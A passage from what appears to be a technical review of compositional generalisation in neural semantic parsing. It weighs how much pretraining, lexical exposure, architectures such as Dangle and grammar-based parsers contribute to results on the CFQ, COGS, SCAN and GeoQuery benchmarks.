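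More recent pretrained models do well on CFQ without a special format. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two general-purpose language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which averaged 81.1% and 78.7% on the CFQ MCD splits. Both models are smaller than T5-11B but score about twice as high, so size alone cannot explain the improvement. Furrer and colleagues had suggested that pretraining on query languages as well as English might help, and the newer models were trained on a lot of code. Fu and Liu did not test whether this caused the higher scores.

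The same two models got 11.9% and 18.4% on SCAN's length split. Fu and Liu then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each training command and receives a reward for how good each complete answer is. The best result on the length split was 23.4%, only slightly above what CGPS scored in 2019. On the "turn left" split, neither model reached 80% with either kind of training, while a standard Transformer with no pretraining had scored 99.6%.

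## How much of the gain on new word uses is real

Pretraining seems to help far more on COGS than on CFQ. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned T5-base on the COGS training set and got 83.3% on the new kinds of sentence, against 32.3% for the same network without its pretrained weights. A model with no structural generalisation could score at most 85.7%, so the 83.3% suggests that T5 had nearly mastered known words in new positions but generalised little to new structures.

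Pretraining may not be the cause of even that much of the gain. T5's pretraining text probably included the test words in their "new" positions many times, and a well-tuned network with no pretraining gets almost the same score.

### Pretraining on other languages, code and proteins

Orhan repeated the experiment with mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and Marian, a small translation model trained here only to turn German into French. Their pretraining data contained little or no English.

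| Model | Pretraining data | COGS (%) | SCAN, add jump (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | none | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| T5-base | English web pages | 83.3 | 93.6 |
| mT5-base | 101 languages, under 5% English | 83.4 | 9.7 |
| CodeT5-base | mostly program code | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| Protein model, T5-base size | protein sequences | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Marian | none | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| Marian | German and French | 83.4 | 62.7 |

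These results show that a model can do well on COGS without having read large amounts of English. Orhan also took them as evidence against Furrer and colleagues' view that the gain comes from similar words. That may be right for COGS, but the SCAN results are less clear. English T5 scored 93.6% on "add jump", where knowledge of English words should matter most, while the multilingual model and the code model stayed below 10%. Only the German-French model did well on it without English.

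The protein model did worse on COGS than T5-base with no pretraining, and Orhan concluded that the pretraining data must resemble the task to some degree. But the protein model had no English vocabulary, so Orhan gave it T5's and trained all the word vectors from scratch during fine-tuning. This change may have contributed as much to the poor result as the pretraining on proteins did.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Without pretraining, Marian (74 million weights) scored 62.7%, T5-base (220 million) 32.3% and a 3-billion-weight T5 15.5%. Orhan thinks the larger networks probably overfit, since COGS has only about 24,000 training sentences. With pretraining, all three scored between 83% and 84%, so the gain ranged from 21 to 69 points.

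### The hedgehog objection

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, argue that pretraining violates two conditions of the COGS test. The pretraining text almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as an object, and it contains the word far more often than the one time COGS allows. The same is true of "jump" in SCAN.

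They compare the problem to the wug test, in which the psychologist Jean Berko asked children in 1958 for the plural of an invented word, "wug". A child who answered "wugs" must have applied a rule. If Berko had asked about slugs, a correct answer would not have shown that the child applied a rule, because the child could have remembered hearing "slugs".

One reply is that the control still holds where it matters, because T5 has never seen a sentence with "hedgehog" as an object *paired with a COGS logical form*, so it still has to work out the logical form. Kim and colleagues answer that this tests something different, namely whether a model can adapt to a task when some words appear in new places. COGS was meant to test whether knowing what "X saw Y" means is enough to understand "Y saw X" without ever having seen it.

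For someone who wants a working parser, earlier exposure to "hedgehog" is one of the benefits of pretraining. But for someone comparing pretraining with an architecture that composes meanings by rule, a score that depends on having seen the combination before is misleading.

### Replacing the words with invented ones

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they replaced each restricted word, in both the sentence and the logical form, with a string of letters such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw". They made short and long strings, some fully random and some alternating consonants and vowels to look more like English. They searched C4, the collection of web pages used to pretrain T5, to check that none of the strings occurred there.

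Accuracy might drop after this change because T5 has trouble with new combinations, or just because it has trouble with strange words wherever they appear. To separate these causes, Kim and colleagues built an additional set of 12,000 sentences, Test-Lex, in which the restricted words stay in their familiar positions. If the training set has "The bahufowu ate the cake", Test-Lex might have "The bahufowu ate the donut", while the generalisation test might have "The girl saw the bahufowu", which puts the strange word in a new position, as the object.

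The second remedy gives each restricted word a new embedding, the vector that a network stores for a token. Unlike "bahufowu", which T5 splits into shorter pieces that it already has embeddings for, a new token has no embedding learned in pretraining. Kim and colleagues tried three starting points for the new embeddings: random numbers, the average of the existing embeddings plus some noise, and slots in T5's vocabulary that went unused in pretraining.

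| Form of the restricted words (T5-base, %) | All types | Lexical types only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Long random strings | 68.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| Short random strings | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Long word-like strings | 69.0 | 79.5 | 73.9 |
| Short word-like strings | 64.2 | 74.0 | 69.9 |
| New embeddings, random start | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New embeddings, average start | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
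| New embeddings, unused slots | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

Invented strings lowered the overall score by 14 to 19 points, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that uncontrolled exposure during pretraining had led to overestimates of generalisation. But their Test-Lex results suggest that the loss comes from the unfamiliar words themselves and not from putting them in new positions, because T5 did at least as well with invented strings in new combinations as in familiar ones. T5 therefore does seem able to use a word as an object after training on it only as a subject, even if the word was absent from its pretraining data, although it makes more mistakes with such words in every position.

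Orhan's German-French model is also hard to reconcile with the exposure argument. Its pretraining data can hardly have contained English words like "hedgehog" very often, yet the model scored 83.4% with the ordinary COGS words. Exposure clearly helps T5, but it can't be the only way to get a high score.

### A replication on three datasets

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) repeated the experiment with invented strings and extended it to SCAN and GeoQuery. It also included BART (another pretrained sequence-to-sequence model) and a Transformer with no pretraining. The ranges below cover random and word-like strings.

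| Accuracy (%) | T5 | BART | Transformer, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, ordinary words | 82.9 | 78.6 | 56.1 |
| COGS, invented words | 48.0–50.0 | 33.5–44.5 | 56.6–57.6 |
| SCAN "turn left", ordinary words | 70.3 | 63.1 | 64.8 |
| SCAN "turn left", invented words | 17.7–20.0 | 23.9–37.7 | 60.4–61.9 |
| GeoQuery TMCD, ordinary words | 54.1 | 48.2 | 37.9 |
| GeoQuery TMCD, invented words | 43.1–43.3 | 40.8–41.4 | 37.5–37.6 |

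The unpretrained Transformer's scores barely changed, as expected, since every word is new to it at the start of training. With the invented words, it overtook both pretrained models on COGS and SCAN. On GeoQuery, where people wrote the questions, T5's lead shrank from 16 points to about 6.

T5's COGS score with invented words was about 15 to 20 points lower than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. Sun and colleagues also had no equivalent of Test-Lex. The closest is their random split of GeoQuery, where invented words lowered T5's score by only 3 or 4 points, compared with 11 on the TMCD split. This hints that on GeoQuery, unlike on COGS, invented words do more harm in new combinations. However, the two splits differ in other ways, and BART does not show the same pattern.

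### New embeddings and the claim of inverse scaling

New embeddings lowered accuracy much more than invented strings did. With a random start, T5-base got 79.3% on Test-Lex but only 36.8% on the lexical types, so the new positions alone accounted for a drop of more than 40 points. The model had perfectly learned every training sentence containing the new tokens. It could also write them, since about 97% of its answers on the lexical types included at least one. It usually got the rest of the logical form wrong.

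Kim and colleagues point out that a system with the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn described would do equally well whichever vectors represented the words. T5's performance varied with the vectors.

To test whether pretraining itself was the cause, they then pretrained T5-small on different amounts of Wikipedia text, fine-tuned each version on COGS with new embeddings, and compared the results with those of the standard T5-small.

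| Pretraining tokens | All types (%) | Test-Lex minus lexical types (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 67.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 million | 60.2 | 2.5 |
| 25 million | 53.8 | 2.4 |
| 50 million | 51.6 | 8.4 |
| 100 million | 78.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 72.2 | 4.1 |
| 1 trillion (standard T5-small, C4) | 27.9 | 47.8 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as training data grows. Accuracy does drop from 75% with no pretraining to 28% with the full amount, but not steadily. It falls up to 50 million tokens, then jumps to its highest value at 100 million. The rank correlation between data and accuracy is weak and not statistically significant at the usual threshold (ρ = −0.29, p = .07).

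They put more weight on the last column, where the gap grows with the amount of data (r = 0.45, p < .01). But this trend seems to rest on a single model. The gap stays between 2 and 9 points for the first seven rows, with no clear direction, then jumps to 48 in the last. That last model was trained on a thousand times more text than the one before it, and on C4 instead of Wikipedia, because processing C4 took too much compute for the smaller runs. The results show that the standard T5-small handles new embeddings badly. Showing that the damage grows steadily with data would require several models trained on the same kind of text, in amounts between a billion and a trillion tokens.

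### Are new embeddings a fair test?

In a network without pretraining, every embedding starts out random, so the new words are no different from the rest. In a pretrained network, the old embeddings and the other weights have adapted to each other during long pretraining, but the new embeddings have not. The difference between 75% and 28% may therefore reflect this mismatch more than how well either network composes meanings.

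In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested BERT-style models saved at different points in pretraining. They gave the models sentences of the form "The *x* is *y*", with random embeddings in both slots, and checked whether the networks' internal vectors revealed which word was the noun and which the adjective. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fell to chance. As the embeddings came to hold more information about each word, the networks relied more on the embedding and less on the rest of the sentence. In small models trained on an artificial version of the task, resetting weights during training preserved the ability to handle random embeddings. So pretraining doesn't have to destroy this ability, although ordinary pretraining seems to.

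Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, show how much a model's accuracy on new words depends on the embedding itself. They gave Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, one example sentence for each of two new words from different categories, such as a noun and a verb. The model then had to choose which word fitted another sentence. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the rest of the network and trained only the embeddings of two special tokens, a separator and a placeholder that stood in for every new word. After this training, on thousands of words, accuracy rose to 83%.

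The placeholder was the same for all words, so its embedding could not store anything about a particular word. The frozen network must already have been able to infer a word's category from context, once it received the word in a usable form. In COGS, each new embedding has only one training sentence to help it reach such a form. Patel and colleagues' SCAN experiment suggests the same, since their pretrained Transformer generalised to "jump" only when they froze most of its weights. Kim and colleagues did not try freezing T5.

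The problem could instead be fine-tuning in general. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the longer a model is pretrained, the more its performance drops when its weights are changed, even by random noise. A 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was 2 to 3% worse after fine-tuning than a copy pretrained on only 2.3 trillion. They did not find this effect in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. T5-small has only about 60 million weights and was pretrained on a trillion tokens, so it is likely to be fragile in this way. But this fragility is unlikely to be the main explanation, because T5-base was also pretrained on a trillion tokens and still got 96% on the lexical types after fine-tuning on ordinary words.

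New embeddings do not always fail. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023), which tested BERT-style models with new tokens, reports that the models carried new nouns over from one sentence structure to another when the verb was familiar. However, they did not carry a new verb over between types of construction the way people do.

The new-embedding test is useful for anyone who plans to add tokens to a trained model, and it gives good evidence that T5 does not apply its rules to arbitrary symbols. But it is a poor measure of what pretraining contributes to composition, because it disadvantages only the pretrained model. Invented strings are the fairer control, and they are closer to the invented words psychologists use with children.

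### Nearly the same score without pretraining

Even if the whole gain from 32% to 83% were real, it would not show that lexical generalisation *needs* pretraining. *The Devil is in the Detail* traces much of the failure of Kim and Linzen's original Transformer to how they decided when to stop training.

Kim and Linzen used early stopping, which ends training once the model stops improving on a held-out set of ordinary sentences. On COGS, a Transformer soon gets almost all of those right, so training usually stops while the model is still getting better at new combinations. Turning off early stopping in their code raised the generalisation score from 35% to 65%. The original setup was also very unstable, and changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5%.

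Three more changes brought the score to 81%, with little variation between runs: fixing the learning rate, removing label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, and changing how the model scales its embeddings. Scaling matters because a Transformer adds a vector for each word's position to the word's own vector, and if one is much larger, the other can have little effect on the sum. None of these changes gives the model any information about grammar. Akyürek and Andreas reached 83% in the same year, also without pretraining, using a model that learns a lexicon.

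Against an 81% baseline, pretraining adds about two points on COGS, not the fifty it had seemed to add. The comparison slightly favours the unpretrained model. COGS has no separate set of new combinations for tuning, so the settings behind the 81% were chosen using the test results, whereas Orhan did not tune T5 at all. One real benefit of pretraining may be to make results less sensitive to the choice of settings.

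With invented words, the unpretrained model probably does better than T5-base. Renaming "hedgehog" to "bahufowu" makes no difference to a network with no prior exposure to either word, so its score should stay at 81%, while T5-base drops to between 64% and 69%.

The same tuning barely helped on CFQ. On the MCD splits, the tuned Transformers averaged 20%, about one point above the earlier baseline and well below even pretrained T5-small. Better settings can replace pretraining when the test puts a known word into a known structure, but they have not done so on tests that combine many parts in new ways.

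### Invented words and newer models

T5 is an old model, and more recent tests with invented words use different tasks, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would do on a modified COGS. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing the contrast between strings and embeddings. It trained Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on logic problems written with made-up words. Switching to a fresh set of made-up words hardly affected accuracy, but replacing them with symbols such as "x2435" caused a large drop. Training on many small learning problems reduced this weakness, and the largest model got 86.9% on the symbols, compared with 57.8% with the baseline method.

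Results are much worse when the whole vocabulary is new. *DecompSR* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o4-mini, two OpenAI models now well out of date, on questions about the relative positions of objects. The prompt included five examples, each in both English and a nonsense language. On one-step questions, GPT-4o fell from 99% in English to 37% in the nonsense language, and o4-mini from 99% to 51%. With two or more steps, accuracy dropped to chance. This test is much harder than COGS because the model has to work out what every word means, without a dictionary, before it can combine anything.

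Two studies are more favourable. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that language models can follow the rules of newly invented languages. To rule out earlier exposure, it searched eight training corpora for the distinctive prompts and answers and found none. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with invented words. The models could make sense of a new word in an unexpected construction, but they did not learn to avoid a use that people avoid because the language already has another way of saying the same thing.

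A third way to control exposure is to edit the pretraining text and keep the test words as they are. For COGS, this would mean deleting every sentence with "hedgehog" as an object and keeping those with it as the subject. The word would then have a normal, well-trained embedding, but the model would never have seen it as an object. Linguists already use this method for other questions. For example, *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) trained models on text without particular uses of particular verbs, such as "Tom made me laugh".

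*Under the Influence* (2026) applied the method at a larger scale, removing up to 5.6 billion tokens. It also describes mixed results from earlier work. Misra and Mahowald found in 2024 that Transformers still accept phrases like "a beautiful five days" even when their training text contains none, because they can learn from related phrases. In another 2024 experiment, models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

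Deleting sentences with a particular word in a particular position is fairly easy, but structural generalisation is harder to control this way. Kim and colleagues note that one would have to find and remove every sentence with, say, three or more nested phrases like "on the table", and then pretrain the model again.

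## One pretrained encoder, RoBERTa, in two architectures

The COGS experiments above mostly keep the network the same and vary its pretraining. In *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Zheng and Lapata (2021) instead kept one pretrained encoder, RoBERTa, and changed the architecture around it. On CFQ, this raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.1%, a bigger improvement than Furrer and colleagues got by going from the smallest T5 to the largest.

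Their design, Dangle, contains no grammar and doesn't build trees, so it can show whether architecture matters for a pretrained model, but not whether that architecture needs built-in linguistic structure.

### Entangled representations

An encoder gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. In "the cake on the table in a house", the vector for "table" has to record both that the cake is on the table and that the table is in a house. Zheng and Lapata argue that networks mix such facts together, which they call entanglement, so that a change in one disturbs the other.

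They demonstrated this with a toy task. Each input has the form *e r₁ e r₂ e*, where *e* is always the same symbol and *r₁* and *r₂* are relations, comparable to words like "in" and "with", with ten possible values each. The network has to name the left and right relations. In the training set, one value of *r₁* appears with all ten values of *r₂*, and the other nine appear only in short inputs, *e r₁ e*. The test set consists of the 90 missing pairs.

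A small Transformer trained to name only the right-hand relation got it right 100% of the time. When it had to learn both relations, its accuracy on the right-hand one fell to about 55%. Zheng and Lapata attribute the drop to the fact that networks tend to learn the simplest function that works. That function ignores *r₁* if only *r₂* matters, but if both matter, the vector for the middle *e* has to carry both, and an unfamiliar *r₁* then interferes with reading *r₂*.

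The two versions also differ in their data, since the network with one task never saw the short inputs. But a further test supports the same explanation. Zheng and Lapata trained on both relations again, this time marking the relevant symbols with 1 1 1 0 0 for the left-hand relation and 0 0 1 1 1 for the right-hand one. Accuracy rose to 97% on the right-hand relation and was 100% on the left-hand one.

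They conclude that networks can capture structure and don't just memorise sentences, contrary to what critics in the tradition of Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest. But the result also partly supports those critics, because the same Transformer generalised or failed depending on how the experimenters presented the task. Nothing in its basic design ensured that it would generalise.

### Encoding the sentence again at every step

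Real sentences don't come with marks showing which words matter. Dangle uses the output written so far as a substitute. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model encodes the input once and uses the same vectors for every output token. Dangle encodes it again before each token. To write token *t*, it joins the input *x*, the output so far *y* and a blank:

$$C_t = [x_1, \ldots, x_n,\; y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1},\; \text{blank}]$$

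The encoder processes this whole sequence, and a small network (an MLP) predicts the next token from the vector at the blank:

$$H_t = f_{\text{Encoder}}(C_t) \qquad\quad p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = f_{\text{MLP}}(h_{t,n+t})$$

Suppose the sentence is "A boy ate the cake on the table in a house" and the output so far ends with `cake.nmod.on(x4,`. The next token must identify what the cake is on. The encoder can now build vectors suited to predicting that token and ignore the house.

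Zheng and Lapata argue for re-encoding because an ordinary decoder, although it also attends to different words at each step, can only select from vectors the encoder has already computed. If an unfamiliar combination has corrupted those vectors, selecting among them won't help.

Dangle's disadvantage is that it repeats the work for every output token, which raises running time from O(*n*² + *m*²) to O(*m*(*n*² + *m*²)) for an input of length *n* and an output of length *m*. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) studied the same trade-off in general language modelling. Most current language models store and reuse earlier computations, which takes time proportional to *n*² for a text of *n* tokens, while recomputing everything takes time proportional to *n*³. In small-scale experiments, recomputing improved results on addition, in-context learning and language modelling. Some of Dangle's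 benefit may therefore come simply from more computation per token.

### The gain on CFQ

Zheng and Lapata's baseline attaches an ordinary two-layer decoder to RoBERTa. The table also includes the T5-11B model that Furrer and colleagues trained on simplified queries, and HPD, a model designed for CFQ.

| Accuracy on CFQ (%) | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary decoder | 60.6 | 33.6 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
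| RoBERTa with Dangle | 78.3 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| T5-11B, simplified queries | 61.6 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 42.1 |
| HPD, no pretraining | 72.0 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 67.3 |

Both RoBERTa models start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same examples, so pretraining can't explain the 22.7-point difference between them. This is the study's clearest evidence that architecture still matters after pretraining.

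The comparison is imperfect because the baseline's decoder starts from random weights, whereas Dangle has no separate decoder and passes the output through RoBERTa's pretrained layers. Dangle also predicts a token at a blank, which resembles the hidden-word task from RoBERTa's pretraining. It may therefore make better use of the pretraining, apart from any effect on entanglement. But a pretrained decoder can't be enough by itself, since T5-11B has one and scored only 42.1%.

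Zheng and Lapata also measured entanglement directly. They took the final vectors that each model used to predict a given output symbol, calculated how much these varied between sentences, and divided that by the variation between different symbols. A lower ratio means context interferes less. On the CFQ test questions, Dangle reduced the ratio from 0.30 to 0.08. This fits their explanation, although any change that made the model more accurate might also have made its vectors more consistent.

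HPD, introduced in *Hierarchical Poset Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Language* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020), reaches a similar score with a very different method. A CFQ query is a list of conditions whose order doesn't affect the meaning, but a sequence decoder has to write them in some order, so its prediction of each condition depends on the ones before it. If two relations never occurred together in training, the decoder may wrongly leave out the second. HPD therefore treats the query as a partially ordered set, or poset, in which only some elements have a fixed order, and predicts the unordered elements in parallel. It begins with a sketch of the query that has slots for relations and names, finds candidates for the slots in a phrase table, and then checks each resulting path against the question.

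Guo and colleagues report a mean of 69.0% for HPD, slightly above the figure that Zheng and Lapata quote. Accuracy fell to 56.7% when they used a sequence decoder for the sketch instead, and to 55.9% with a tree decoder. A tree decoder used alone averaged about 12%, below the LSTM with no special structure. So built-in structure can match pretraining plus Dangle on CFQ, but this depends on which structure is used. HPD assumes that conditions are unordered, which suits database queries, whereas Dangle also works for translation.

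*LAGr* (2022) takes another structured approach, in which the parser labels the nodes and edges of a graph. It reports better results than ordinary sequence-to-sequence models on all three CFQ splits and suggests a pretrained encoder as an obvious next improvement.

### Deeper nesting in COGS

The COGS results are harder to interpret, because Zheng and Lapata did not include RoBERTa with an ordinary decoder. They used T5-base as the pretrained baseline because they had found in early experiments that a pretrained decoder was critical for good performance on COGS.

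| Accuracy on COGS (%) | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | Phrases moved from object to subject | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 3.4 | 8.9 | 0 | 85.5 |
| The same with Dangle | 11.4 | 5.7 | 0 | 85.9 |
| Transformer, relative positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| The same with Dangle | 13.8 | 13.5 | 0 | 85.4 |
| T5-base | 12.5 | 18.0 | 0 | 85.9 |
| RoBERTa with Dangle | 24.6 | 34.7 | 0 | 87.6 |

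RoBERTa with Dangle scored about twice as high as T5-base on both kinds of nesting, but its overall score was only 1.7 points higher because 18 of the 21 types are lexical. There is no plain RoBERTa baseline, so the improvement over T5-base could come from Dangle, RoBERTa, or both.

Every model got every sentence like "The cake on the table burned" wrong. Zheng and Lapata attribute this to the order of terms in the training outputs, where the agent or theme always comes before a preposition.

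The scores also depend on two choices that make the task somewhat easier. The Transformers described here as unpretrained started with GloVe word vectors, which are learned from a large body of text, and Zheng and Lapata chose their settings using a sample of the generalisation set.

Dangle also benefited more from extra examples of nesting. Zheng and Lapata moved sentences with up to five levels of nesting from the test set to the training set and tested on deeper ones. A Transformer with relative positions that used Dangle improved from 13.5% to 44.3% on prepositional phrases, while the same Transformer without Dangle reached 4.6%. On clauses, the final scores were 27.2% with Dangle and 1.4% without it. Neither model could yet handle arbitrary depth.

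### Other ways to improve the same encoder

Dangle is not the only change that helps RoBERTa on CFQ. Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Regularization Training for Compositional Generalization*, left the architecture alone and added two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha L_r + \beta L_p$$

L_ce is the ordinary prediction error. L_r pulls together the vectors of the same token in different sentences and pushes apart the vectors of different tokens. L_p penalises the model for giving different predictions when it processes the same example twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time.

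With this loss, RoBERTa's score on CFQ rose from 43.4% to 62.1%, only four points below Dangle, and the model took no longer to answer. This is a serious objection to treating Dangle's result as proof that the architecture has to change. It also supports the diagnosis of entanglement, because the penalty on vectors targets that problem. Removing the vector penalty lowered the score to 52.5%, while removing the penalty on predictions lowered it to 59.0%.

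Two other teams, which shared several members, combined information from different layers of the encoder. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization*, argued that the earlier diagnosis was incomplete because the information passed to each decoder layer is also entangled. Their model learns a separate mixture of encoder layers for each decoder layer, and it scored 59.4% on CFQ. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Representation Fusion for Compositional Generalization*, suggested that networks lose information from earlier layers, and reached 52.4% by feeding it back in. These different changes all improved on the baseline's 43.4%, which suggests that the baseline made poor use of what RoBERTa had learned.

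A model with a RoBERTa encoder can also generalise to deeper nesting than its training data contains, even without a tree-building parser. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) describes one that assigns each input word a collection of output tokens and then orders them. RoBERTa may, however, have learned something like trees during pretraining.

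### Do pretraining and architecture add to each other?

On CFQ, adding Dangle to a pretrained encoder clearly helps. Zheng and Lapata did not report CFQ results for Dangle without pretraining, so it is unknown whether pretraining helps Dangle there. The comparison is available on COGS, where Dangle with relative positions scored 13.8% on clauses and 13.5% on prepositional phrases without RoBERTa, and 24.6% and 34.7% with it. But RoBERTa is also a larger network, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of pretraining.

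The size of any interaction is also uncertain. Adding T5's gain over the Transformer with relative positions to Dangle's gain gives expected scores of 26.3% on clauses and 31.5% on prepositional phrases. These are close to the scores of RoBERTa with Dangle, which suggests that the benefits simply add up. Starting from the Transformer with absolute positions gives expected scores of only 20.5% and 14.8%, which suggests that the benefits reinforce each other.

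Yin and colleagues come closer to a complete four-way comparison on CFQ, though for a training method instead of an architecture.

| Mean accuracy on CFQ, MCD (%) | Ordinary loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer, no pretraining | 23.0 | 39.2 |
| RoBERTa encoder | 43.4 | 62.1 |

The new loss added 16 points without pretraining and 19 with it. The similar gains suggest that the loss corrects a weakness that pretraining largely fails to fix, although the two networks also differ in other ways. In contrast, Herzig and colleagues' output format helped mainly when the model was pretrained.

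A later test has a properly matched pretrained baseline. In *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Zheng and Lapata (2022) reduced the computation Dangle needs by re-encoding only at intervals. They added this version, R-Dangle, to BART-large and tested it on SMCalFlow-CS, a set of human-written calendar requests that combine different skills. The outputs average about 100 tokens, so re-encoding at short intervals took too much computation. Adding R-Dangle raised accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3% with 8 training examples of such combinations, from 47.2% to 50.6% with 16, and from 61.9% to 64.1% with 32. The architecture therefore still improved on pretraining alone, but only by two to four points, far less than on CFQ.

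In the same study, Dangle helped less when the baseline model was larger. On an English-to-Chinese translation test without pretraining, the original Dangle had reduced the share of new phrases translated wrongly from 30.5% to 22.8%. A larger ordinary Transformer reached 23.4% without Dangle. Adding Dangle to the larger model reduced this to 19.7%, about half the original improvement.

RoBERTa and BART are from the same generation as T5. Newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B already do much better on CFQ after ordinary fine-tuning than RoBERTa does with Dangle. Zheng and Lapata's results show that a better architecture could compensate for weaknesses in those earlier models, but not that current models would gain as much from it.

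## T5 and BART against grammar-based parsers on COGS

Dangle improved accuracy on nested phrases without any grammar, but scored zero on sentences where a phrase moves from object to subject. Two parsers that combine meanings by explicit rules, the AM parser and LeAR, get most of these sentences right. *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser* (Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller, 2022) adapts the AM parser to COGS and compares it with LeAR. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) compares both parsers with fine-tuned T5 and BART, and investigates why the pretrained models fail. These two studies make the strongest case for built-in structure, although some of the parsers' advantages on COGS have little to do with grammar.

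### Building a meaning from a tree

One of the COGS test sentences is "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". Its logical form represents three facts: the baby screamed, the baby was on the tray, and the tray was in the house. No training sentence has a prepositional phrase attached to its subject.

The AM parser represents a meaning as a graph, with nodes for words and labelled edges for the relations between them. A neural network chooses a small piece of graph for each word. The piece for "screamed" is a node with an empty slot for whoever screams. The piece for "on" has two slots, one for the thing located and one for its location. Another network decides which words combine, and this gives a tree. Fixed rules then turn the tree into a graph, using the two operations that give the parser its name. *Apply* fills a slot in one graph with the main node of another. *Modify* attaches a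 graph to a node as extra information, and that node remains the main one. Leaving aside "the", the example takes five steps:

1. Apply puts "house" into the location slot of "in".
2. Modify attaches "in the house" to "tray".
3. Apply puts "tray" into the location slot of "on".
4. Modify attaches "on a tray in the house" to "baby".
5. Apply puts "baby" into the empty slot of "screamed".

The last step is the same as for "The baby screamed", because "baby" is still the main node however much is attached to it. The parser can still choose the wrong tree. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, an earlier and longer version of the study, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) report that the parser's typical error on this sentence is to make the nearest noun, "house", the one who screams and to attach "baby" somewhere arbitrary.

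LeAR comes from Liu, An and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization*. One module builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring pieces of the sentence with the highest score. The other labels the tree, giving each word a basic meaning and each larger phrase an operation from a fixed list. ON and IN each take two entities and return an entity, while FillFrame puts an entity into a verb's meaning as its agent, theme or recipient. For the same sentence, the steps are:

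1. IN(tray, house) gives an entity, the tray in the house.
2. ON(baby, tray in the house) gives another entity, the baby on that tray.
3. FillFrame(baby on that tray, scream) gives the complete statement, with the baby as agent.

LeAR can replace a finished phrase's vector with one of a few learned symbols (two on COGS) before combining the phrase with anything else. "The baby" and "the baby on a tray in the house" can therefore be the same input to the next step. Without this replacement, which Liu and colleagues call abstraction, accuracy on COGS fell from 97.7% to 94.5%. A bigger drop, to 80.7%, came from replacing the network that computes each phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts with one that uses only the phrase's start and end positions.

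Neither parser needs trees in its training data. LeAR tries out a tree and a set of operations, computes the resulting meaning and receives a reward according to how many conditions it shares with the correct one:

$$R = \frac{|S_{\text{predicted}} \cap S_{\text{correct}}|}{|S_{\text{predicted}} \cup S_{\text{correct}}|}$$

If the predicted and correct meanings have four conditions each and share three, the reward is 3/5. The parser has to find the tree, but its designers decided in advance what counts as a tree and which operations it may contain.

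### Results by type

Yao and Koller fine-tuned the base versions of T5 and BART and averaged the scores from five runs. The parsers' scores come from Weißenhorn and colleagues, who also reran LeAR.

| Accuracy on COGS (%) | Phrases moved from object to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
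| BART-base | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| AM parser | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| LeAR | 92.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.9 |

All four models do well on the lexical types, but only the parsers do well on the structural ones. T5's low scores on the two nesting types might reflect a general weakness with length, since those test sentences are longer than any in training. But T5 also got every sentence wrong in the type that moves a phrase from object to subject, which, as Yao and Koller point out, changes the structure without making the sentence longer.

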